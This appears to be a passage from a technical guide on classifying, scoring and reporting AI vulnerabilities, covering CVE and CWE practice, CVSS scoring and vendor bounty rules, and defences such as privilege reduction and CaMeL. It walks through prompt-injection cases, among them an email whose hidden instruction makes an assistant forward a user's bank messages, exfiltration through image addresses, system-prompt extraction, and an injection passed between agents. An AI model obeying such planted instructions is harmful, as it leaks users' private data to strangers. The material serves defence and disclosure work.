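The CVE Program has been discussing these questions since at least January 2025, when its AI Working Group was working on a survey, a series of blog posts, clearer terminology and "guardrails" for assigning IDs, according to its minutes (CVE Program, 2025). MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites a post from 18 February 2025 titled *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*. CNAs still have to follow the operational rules, which only the CVE Board can change.

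By October, the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products that contain AI. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for 1 October, it concentrates on prompt injection and on bugs in model deserialisation, the step in which a program rebuilds a model from a file. The playbook is meant to clarify when such problems should get CVE IDs. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

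This supports NVIDIA's general approach, but "most" allows exceptions, and the playbook was still a draft. The Board was discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and attendees wanted more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. A maintainer shouldn't cite the minutes as settled policy.

### OpenAI's rules for its own products

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products, so it has had to decide which reports get CVE IDs. In its policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through separate channels. It still calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

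The policy covers problems that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, which is consistent with excluding the typical jailbreak. A prompt injection that leaked a user's files because of a missing permission check should still be covered, even if the reporter called it a jailbreak.

OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but not to problems on its own servers. This is reasonable when users have nothing to install. However, under the CVE Program's rules, the use of cloud technology can't be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID, and the program has a tag for records that concern only hosted services. It also recommends an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw received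 one although customers had no patch to install. Without such a record, a company whose data may have leaked has a harder time finding out what happened. OpenAI should make an exception for serious leaks, which it can do because its policy is worded "generally".

OpenAI also limits IDs to "important" security issues that someone can exploit. The CVE Program, in guidance for a pilot in which AI labs assign IDs to flaws they find, says that any public disclosure that meets its criteria should get an ID regardless of severity. The pilot covers labs as researchers, so the guidance doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's policy on its own products, but a minor flaw could get an ID under the guidance and not under OpenAI's policy.

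OpenAI's decision not to assign a CVE ID isn't always final. If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA declines to assign an ID, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) has to judge whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the ID.

### Choosing a weakness class

For a prompt injection, the obvious choice is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", a subtype of command injection. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and it entered the catalogue that November. MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse a user's input with the developer's instructions.

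MITRE advises using CWE-1427 when the fault lies in how the product neutralised input while generating the prompt, which is narrower than the class's title suggests. A different class might be needed if the main problem is that a developer put a secret in the prompt, that the product used third-party text it shouldn't have trusted, or that a user jailbroke the model. MITRE gives indirect prompt injection as a possible case of misplaced trust, so CWE-1427 may not be the right class for the email that Marvin obeyed, even though "prompt injection" is listed as an alternative name for it.

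According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a product has CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", if it uses a generative model whose output it can't directly control and doesn't adequately check that output against its security, content or privacy policy.

Because CWE-1426 mentions content, it can apply to some jailbreaks. A homework helper for children has this weakness if the company behind it promises that it will never explain how to make drugs, but passes on the model's answers unchecked. The weights on the laptop don't have the weakness, because they are only a file and don't use a model's output. Even for the homework helper, a CNA would have to find a security impact before assigning a CVE ID.

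The choice is easier if the maintainer starts with the change to the code that would remove the flaw. Several of the cases discussed earlier then fit ordinary classes:

| Change that would remove the flaw | Suitable class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop message text from turning into control tokens | CWE-1427 | A forged role marker in an email |
| Check the model's answer against a stated policy | CWE-1426 | The homework helper |
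| Stop running model-written text as a program | CWE-94, code injection | Vanna's chart code |
| Check that a file path stays inside the project | CWE-22, path traversal | Theia's file tools |
| Check the user's permission before returning a record | CWE-862, missing authorization | A search tool that returns another user's notes |
| Remove a privilege that the agent doesn't need | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Marvin's unrestricted forwarding |

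A product can fit a weakness class without having a vulnerability. If Marvin's owner had chosen to let it forward mail anywhere without asking, CWE-250 would describe a weakness in the design, but forwarding the mail would not violate any security guarantee.

### MITRE's ratings and the NCSC's doubts

In version 4.19.1 of CWE-1427, MITRE rates the effectiveness of two defences. It gives "High" to treating input as untrusted and sanitising it to exclude intentionally misleading or dangerous characters, and "Moderate" to building prompts that separate the user's input from the developer's instructions. It also recommends training the model to ignore malicious input and monitoring the model's output, but doesn't rate either.

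These ratings are hard to reconcile with the NCSC's view that filters, markings and training can only approximate a distinction that the model lacks. MITRE's first example helps to explain the difference. A small application uses a model to compare two entries in the CWE catalogue, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after one of the entry numbers. The developer fixes this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, which leaves no room for an instruction. A "High" rating is fair for an input this narrow. But Marvin has to accept any email, and the NCSC's scepticism is a better guide for products that read free text.

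MITRE's second example has the same problem. An agent's system prompt contains a secret token, and the suggested fix is an instruction telling the model to refuse requests for it. MITRE says this significantly reduces the risk, but then suggests redesigning the agent so that the prompt contains no secrets. Only the redesign guarantees that a user can't extract the token from the prompt.

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. The change log in CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 lists only new demonstrative examples for that release, and the entry's advice on jailbreaks and indirect injection has not changed. The new format can record stages of AI development, and the entry now lists training as a stage when developers can introduce the weakness.

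Other changes matter mainly to people who maintain security tools. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces 16 new weaknesses and a relationship called "Overlaps" for classes that cover some of the same flaws. MITRE also renamed "categories" to "groupings", which can break programs that look for the old name. It published version 4.21 as well, which keeps the old format for programs that haven't been updated.

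### Whether data can have a weakness

One argument for excluding model behaviour is that weights are data and only code can be faulty. NVIDIA comes close to this argument when it says that vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code and "not in the static weight files".

MITRE responds to this kind of argument in a note on category 1446, which groups the weaknesses specific to AI. Most entries in the catalogue describe potentially insecure behaviour, which MITRE says can result from design, code, configuration or data. The distinction between control and data therefore matters less in the catalogue than many people in machine learning assume. For example, a poisoned model can make a product do what an attacker wants without any change to the code.

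MITRE's reply refutes the claim that numbers in a file can't be at fault, but it doesn't show that a jailbreak should get a CVE ID. A weakness becomes a vulnerability only when someone can use it to cause a security impact in a particular product. The laptop user may have exposed insecure behaviour without gaining access to anything.

On the practical question, MITRE's position is close to NVIDIA's. It says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. Of the 17 weaknesses in its view of AI products, 13 are general, such as path traversal and missing authorization. MITRE also admits that attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. A CVE record must not cite CWE-1446, because it is a grouping and not a weakness.

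### Counting AI vulnerabilities

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system used an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. It labelled each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or adversarial AI, meaning an attack on the AI itself. It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

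The system classed roughly 2,000 records (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial AI made up 0.52%, or about 670. Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore described traditional flaws, as NVIDIA and MITRE would expect. Maugeri also found that disclosures of vulnerabilities with adversarial implications began to rise in 2024.

The adversarial figure is sensitive to small error rates because the category is so small. If the system had wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records into it, that would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as it found in total. A classifier can be very accurate overall and still get a rare category badly wrong, though this doesn't show that the system made that many mistakes. Maugeri recommends using fuller advisories, related CWE entries and more advanced language models in future work.

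Counting the records that cite CWE-1427 requires no classifier, but gives a much smaller number. CIRCL's copy from November 2026 lists 29, and an older copy lists only six, the newest of them published in November 2025. Earlier in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the total number of CVE records at 327,000, so the 29 are fewer than one in 10,000.

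A few organisations account for much of this apparently rapid growth. Salesforce assigned four of the six records in the older copy. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns IDs for other people's products, assigned four of ten recent records in the newer copy. More than 530 organisations can assign CVE IDs (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), so the count can rise when one of them starts using the class, even if attacks are no more common.

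Some records also have the wrong tag. CIRCL includes one for an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment (CVE-2026-106020). It describes search order hijacking, in which a program loads an attacker's file because it looks for files in the wrong place. The record mentions a language model only in the name of the weakness class. The class for unsafe search paths is CWE-427, so the tag CWE-1427 is probably a typo.

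Other tags are defensible but put different problems in the same count. The record for Lavish, an editor with a local server that an AI agent uses, lists CWE-1427 and three other classes (CVE-2026-102344). The server didn't authenticate requests, so a malicious website could read the user's files as well as inject prompts into the agent. The record for Vibe-Trading lists only CWE-1427, although the program's failure to check shell commands is a flaw in ordinary code.

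Counting prompt injections by their CWE tag also misses relevant cases. MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 include one that matches Vanna, but Vanna's CVE record classifies the flaw as code injection, which is a good choice for someone who has to fix the library.

Better tagging would correct some of these errors, but CVE records still couldn't show how common jailbreaks are. When OpenAI follows its policy and declines to give a jailbreak an ID, there is usually no record to count.

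## Rating severity and choosing where to report

Developers who accept a report also have to decide how urgent it is. For a prompt injection, that depends more on what the application lets the model do afterwards than on the wording of the attack. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft reserves its top rating, Critical, for injections that steal another user's data or use that user's privileges without any interaction from them. If the user has to click something first, the rating is Important.

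### One instruction in three deployments

Suppose the stranger's email, with its hidden instruction to forward the bank's messages, reaches three versions of Marvin that all use the same model.

One version of Marvin can only chat. Its owner pastes the email into the chat window and asks for a summary, and the model follows the stranger's instructions instead. The worst result is a bad answer, such as a false summary or a claim to have forwarded mail, which this version can't access. Neither the Critical nor the Important rating applies, because the stranger can't get data or use the owner's privileges. This assumes that the window doesn't load images from addresses the model writes, which is how EchoLeak sent data out.

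Another version of the assistant can read the mailbox but can't send anything. The model can find the bank's messages and quote them in its answer, but only the owner sees the answer. The stranger might get them out by having the model write a link whose address contains the private text. The injection is Important if the owner has to click the link, and Critical if the window fetches the address automatically. A report that says only that the assistant "has access to email" omits how the text could get out, which decides the rating.

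The last version reads new mail every morning and can send messages unattended. It forwards the bank's messages while its owner is asleep, so the rating is Critical. The rating is less clear if Marvin acts only when its owner asks for a summary. Microsoft's example of interaction is "one or more clicks", which doesn't settle whether an ordinary request counts. It makes more sense not to count it, because the owner can't use the product without making such requests.

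Severity also depends on how sensitive the data is. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of individual training records as Important if the data is confidential and Low if it is public. The classification covers only Microsoft's own products, but the same approach would work for rating the hospital model that reproduces patients' records.

### Scoring Marvin in CVSS

CVSS requires more decisions. In version 3.1, the scorer chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula calculates a number from them. For example, if the developer of the unattended version of Marvin promised that it would send mail only to saved contacts, the forwarding is a vulnerability that can be scored this way.

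| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attack arrives by email |
| Attack complexity | Low | The stranger only has to send a message |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can write to the owner |
| User interaction | None | Marvin reads the mail on a schedule |
| Scope | Unchanged | Marvin and the mailbox count as one system |
| Confidentiality | High | The stranger receives the bank's messages |
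| Integrity | Low | Marvin sends a message the owner never approved |
| Availability | None | The mail keeps working |

Each value has a fixed weight:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 4.22

CVSS adds the two and rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 8.2, or High.

Now suppose the model obeys the stranger's email only one time in ten. Attack complexity is Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Both partly apply here, because the stranger can send as many emails as he likes but can't make any particular one work. Choosing High changes the weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and lowers the score to 6.5, which is Medium. Because there are only two values, a scorer can distinguish an attack that works 10% of the time from one that works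 40% of the time only by drawing an arbitrary line between them.

Low is usually the better choice for an injection by email. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate of one email. With p = 0.1, twenty emails succeed at least once with a probability of 88%. Repeated attempts on one model aren't really independent, but the stranger can vary the text or write to more people.

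The user interaction metric also fits badly. If Marvin's owner has to ask for the summary, a scorer might choose "Required", which lowers the original score to 7.1. CVSS 4.0 improves on this with a "passive" value for users who do nothing unusual. It also has a metric for attacks that may need several attempts, such as those that must win a race against another process, but that metric has only two values too. Scope is a separate problem in version 3.1. A scorer who treats the mailbox as a system with its own access rules would rate the same email 9.3, which is Critical.

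Published scores don't always separate a mild flaw from a serious one. The flaw that exposed the REMS chat assistant's hidden instructions has a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.3 in CIRCL's collection. So does the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw, which probably lets a stranger's repository run commands on a user's machine. The scorers chose the lowest values for attack complexity and attack requirements in both records, and neither record gives a success rate. They also rated the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which seems too mild if the attacker can run commands. A reporter should send the reasons for each metric's value along with the score.

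### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

Microsoft and VulnCheck disagree about whether extracting a service's system prompt is a vulnerability. Microsoft does not consider it one, whatever method is used. VulnCheck assigned a CVE ID to system prompt extraction in REMS (CVE-2026-126767) and rated it medium severity.

According to CIRCL's copy of the record, VulnCheck rated the attack as causing a low loss of confidentiality and no other harm. If VulnCheck had chosen "None" for confidentiality too, the score would have been zero. The loss counts, according to the record, because the hidden instructions help an attacker write further prompt injections.

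Microsoft now rates the theft of another user's confidential input as Important but exempts system prompts as a category, without giving a reason. Its earlier *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Anthropic doesn't consider extracting Claude's system prompt a security risk and doesn't try to prevent it, because it publishes the prompts itself.

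In its 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of an extracted system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Those criteria are no longer current, but this is the best of the rules for a maintainer to copy. The REMS record mentions internal orchestration instructions, not passwords or customer data. An attacker who knows those instructions still needs a second attack to do any damage, and that attack could be scored separately. On this evidence, Microsoft's answer is better than VulnCheck's. But putting a password in a system prompt is a serious mistake, and Microsoft's exemption, read literally, would exclude a report of that too.

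### A severity scale for jailbreaks

If a user gets drug-making instructions from a model on a laptop, the CVSS score is zero however dangerous the instructions are, because there is no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. It proposed the idea on 30 June 2026, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts, when it redeployed Fable 5 after the US government's order. Anthropic is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

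- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find the technique

If a jailbreak offers no gain over existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

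Other companies have used the same comparison. Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, and Microsoft looks for information on chemical or nuclear weapons that isn't readily available to the public. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. Because Anthropic is behind both the claim and the scale, there is a reason to want somebody else to do the scoring.

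The scale can also mislead because it measures what one jailbreak adds, not the overall level of danger. If several companies release models that are good at hacking, attackers gain less from jailbreaking any one of them, so the ratings fall even though attackers have become more capable.

### Security bounties and safety reports at four companies

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a prompt injection that harms someone else deserves a security or safety team's attention. They disagree mostly about jailbreaks and harmful content.

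Microsoft accepts many content reports through its Security Response Center, the team that handles vulnerabilities. It classes them as in or out of scope but doesn't assign a severity. It considers how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere, and focuses on finished services rather than experiments. The center doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which have to go through the product's own reporting feature or the separate Report a Concern form.

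Google now has a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws, the AI VRP. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme covers problems in which interaction with a generative model is integral to the vulnerability or abuse. Google's examples include an indirect injection that unlocks a door through Google Home and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reports that changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product earns up to $20,000, and stealing sensitive data up to $15,000.

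Google asks users to report concerns about content through the product's feedback button. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* justifies this by saying that the button records details its safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. This is a good reason to report a single bad answer that way, but a weaker one for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because only Google receives the report.

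OpenAI has two public programmes, and its staff move reports between them. The Security Bug Bounty pays for conventional vulnerabilities, including access beyond a user's permissions. It had rewarded 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In November, OpenAI raised the base reward for critical flaws in its core products to as much as $30,000. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that exceptional findings can earn far more.

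OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The program covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent, if they work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, which researchers can apply to join. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it can fix in discrete steps.

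Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to its "modelbugbounty" address. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives a different address, "usersafety", for the same reports. The bounty policy is the safer guide because Anthropic (2026) has closed its older disclosure programme and directs people to the bounty.

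The bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a reporter has to work out where to report it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a box asking permission to run a command. A bypass of that box is a code flaw and in scope, although Anthropic warns that many such reports will be duplicates. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible. This applies only to files in the folder where Claude Code is working, so it wouldn't excuse a flaw like the one in Theia, whose assistant could write outside the project.

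Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for the most serious jailbreaks through a separate programme that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) limits that programme to universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts, and to detailed information about biological threats. Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through another programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

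Anthropic's two main programmes have very different disclosure rules. Someone who finds a vulnerability in its code may report similar flaws to other companies at any time. Participants in the jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Other companies' models may have the same problem, and their developers can't fix what they haven't heard about, though there is a case for keeping biological-weapons jailbreaks secret.

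### Proposals for reporting flaws in models

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) proposed a process for model flaws that don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. The process is called coordinated flaw disclosure, after the coordinated vulnerability disclosure that software companies already practise.

Each developer would publish a two-part card for the complete system. The "intent" describes what the system is supposed to do, with measurable targets where possible, such as a false positive rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. The "scope" excludes known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A reporter submits inputs along with outputs that the model shouldn't produce, and the developer checks whether it can reproduce those outputs and whether they violate the card. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent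 panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter.

The panel would give the laptop user's jailbreak a proper hearing if the model's card promised that the model would refuse such requests. It is also an improvement on policies like Open WebUI's, under which maintainers review their own decisions. But the developer writes the card, and one of the sample scope statements that Cattell and Ghosh offer describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. A developer could copy that statement and reject nearly every report, and the panel would have to agree. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that cards need common standards.

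Later work concentrates on getting reports to the right people. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Cattell and Ghosh's definition of a flaw and on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, which found that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. It compares 12 reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE's ATLAS project had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

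Their own system, FLARE-AI, accepts any kind of flaw. It asks a few questions to classify the report, shows only the further questions that apply, and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can then send that file to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and send it privately. Someone reporting a jailbreak that works on many models therefore doesn't have to fill in a different form for each company. A survey of forms can't show whether the system also gets flaws fixed sooner.

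People who report flaws may also need legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a "safe harbor" for AI research, and organisations that adopt it promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) notes that the promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If Marvin's developer adopted it, a tester would have the developer's support in a dispute with the company that supplied the model, but the promise would not bind that company.

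### Volume, reproducibility and verification

Existing bounty programs are under strain, which is a good reason to be wary of a channel that accepts every flaw. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026) that submissions to HackerOne rose 22% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. HackerOne now checks reporters' identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January after receiving a growing number of unreliable reports, many written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

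Those figures mostly concern flaws in code, where a reporter needs some code to point to. Anyone with a chat window can produce a bad answer, and a form that sends one report to ten organisations could create work for all ten. FLARE-AI's structured files might help recipients recognise duplicates, but they won't make a trivial jailbreak worth reading. Some projects charge for submissions instead. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, require researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty. Ng points out that researchers lose it even if the report is a duplicate, so honest researchers also lose money when someone else reports the same flaw first.

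Whether a model flaw counts as reproducible under OpenAI's 50% rule can depend on how many times somebody tries it. If trials are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least half the time in about 37% of tests with 10 trials, but in only about 3% of tests with 100 trials. Reporters should therefore state the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

The threshold is also a poor measure of severity. An injection that works 10% of the time fails OpenAI's rule, but if an attacker sends it to 1,000 people, about 100 of them may lose data. The rule seems meant to limit the time staff spend on attacks they can't confirm.

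Users of hosted models often can't see which version they are using, and Cattell and Ghosh observe that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, yet most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

To verify reports, Cattell and Ghosh would have software rerun the reported inputs and repeat the test after later updates, in case the flaw returns. This works well for an injection like the one against Marvin, because a program can check whether a harmless test message arrived at an outside address, but it works badly for harmful content. A program can detect that a model answered a question about a pathogen, but an expert has to judge whether the answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. Anthropic therefore gives accepted researchers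 a fixed set of questions and grades the answers against an internal rubric, which is expensive and requires secrecy.

Keeping child sexual abuse material as evidence may be a crime, whatever the reporter's motive. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. Nobody should save or attach such material to prove a flaw.

### Where to send a report

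The first step is to identify whose product failed. The report about Marvin goes to Marvin's developer, even if one of the four companies supplied the model. Reports of a library's own failures go wherever its security policy directs. Researchers should test with their own accounts, which ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists among OpenAI's conditions. The routes for reporting flaws in the four companies' own products are listed below. Anthropic's route for injections is inferred from its exclusions.

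| Finding | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in ordinary code | Security Response Center | Google's other vulnerability reward programmes | Security Bug Bounty | Public security bounty |
| Injection that harms a third party | Security Response Center, with a severity rating | AI VRP | Safety Bug Bounty if it works at least half the time; Security Bug Bounty if it exceeds a user's permissions | Public security bounty if a code flaw allowed it; otherwise the "modelbugbounty" address |
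| Jailbreak | Security Response Center, as a content issue | Feedback button in the product | Private campaign if one is open; otherwise the content-reporting form | Model Safety Bug Bounty for universal biological jailbreaks; HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; "modelbugbounty" for the rest |
| Harmful content without a jailbreak | Security Response Center, except child sexual abuse material | Feedback button in the product | Content-reporting form | "modelbugbounty" address |

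## Building defences in a system that gives a model tools

Marvin's developer has to act on the report about Marvin once it reaches her, although she can't patch the model and doesn't maintain the library. She should assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and build the application so that whoever sent the email gains little. She should start with limits that ordinary code enforces, because they hold whatever the model does. She can then add measures that make the model harder to fool, which make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out.

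### Removing privileges

The easiest defence is to leave a tool out. If Marvin's users want only summaries, Marvin doesn't need a tool for sending mail. Without that tool, no email can make Marvin forward anything. If users want Marvin to send mail, the developer can restrict the tool to saved contacts. OpenAI took a similar approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI was rolling it out to personal accounts in July 2026. Willison approves of it and quotes OpenAI's warning that planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

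A more flexible rule lowers a model's privileges to those of another party only when the model processes that party's information. David C takes this rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger may write to Marvin's owner but may not search the mailbox or send mail in the owner's name. So once a stranger's email enters the prompt, the application should block the search and forwarding tools, even if the model requests them.

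If a prompt contains text from k parties, and Pᵢ is the set of actions open to party i, the model keeps only

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

The owner's request is in the same prompt, but it can't restore the tools the model lost when the stranger's email was added. The application can restore them only by starting a new prompt without the stranger's text.

The rule also covers what the model may read. Suppose Marvin loads the bank's messages and then the stranger's email into one prompt. Marvin can no longer forward anything, but it can still copy the bank's messages into its answer. EchoLeak showed how an answer can leak data through an image address. The stranger has no right to see the bank's messages, so the model shouldn't read them in the same prompt as his email. Marvin's developer can have the model summarise each message in a separate prompt and use ordinary code to list the summaries on one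 page.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects defences of this kind to Biba's integrity model, a much older set of rules for protecting data from improper changes. In that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer change anything above it. Only an endorsement through a trusted channel, such as the owner approving a particular message, can raise the level again.

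Applied strictly, the rule guarantees that a stranger's email can't make Marvin forward anything, however the stranger words it. It also rules out some useful requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an email assistant whose user asks it to reply with whatever information the sender wants. Marvin would have to read the stranger's email, search the mailbox and send a message, and the rule forbids the last two.

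The guarantee also depends on the application knowing who wrote each piece of text. If the owner pastes a paragraph from a web page into a request, the application will treat that paragraph as the owner's words and leave Marvin's privileges intact. Narisetty and colleagues point out that every defence based on labelling text has this problem.

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that lets an assistant act on a stranger's email without letting the email determine the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

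Suppose Marvin's owner types a request to send the price in the plumber's latest email to ann@example.com. A "privileged" model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program, which might look like this (the function names are invented):

```python
email = latest_email_from("plumber")
price = quarantined_model("Extract the price", email)
send_email(to="ann@example.com", body=price)
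```

This fixes the control flow, which is the set of tools that run, their order and the conditions under which they run. The plumber's email can't add a fourth line to the program because the model that writes the program never receives the email. The program is complete before the email arrives, just as the command in a parameterised database query is complete before the value arrives.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts the price. If the email contains a hidden instruction, this model may well follow it and return something other than the price. The interpreter stores whatever the model returns in another variable without showing it to the privileged model.

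A fixed program doesn't make its data safe. If the owner had asked Marvin to send the price to the address given in the email, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the message there without a single extra step. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value z computed from x and y should carry the sources of both and only the readers that both allow:

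sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities to a policy, a small Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. Marvin's developer might write a policy that allows a message if the owner typed the address or if the recipient was already entitled to read everything in the body. That policy would allow the message to Ann because the owner typed her address, but it would deny a message to an address taken from the email unless that recipient was already entitled to read the message's whole body.

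The developer has to write these policies, and a carelessly written one can allow a leak. These policies also cannot check whether the price is correct. If the email causes the quarantined model to return the wrong figure, Ann will receive it.

### Security and cost in tests

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 attacker goals. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the results, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

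A later test found a weakness in CaMeL and greater drawbacks to using it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo to systems in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised ones. They ran 949 poisoned tasks on each of five models, using CaMeL's fixed programs but not its data policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

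Every attack that still succeeded took the same route. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent received a database summary of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. CaMeL kept the summary away from the coordinator's planning model, but the coordinator then put it into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. All three agents were running CaMeL and had followed their own rules.

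Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after that. The fix is worth copying wherever one agent instructs another, including in systems that don't use CaMeL.

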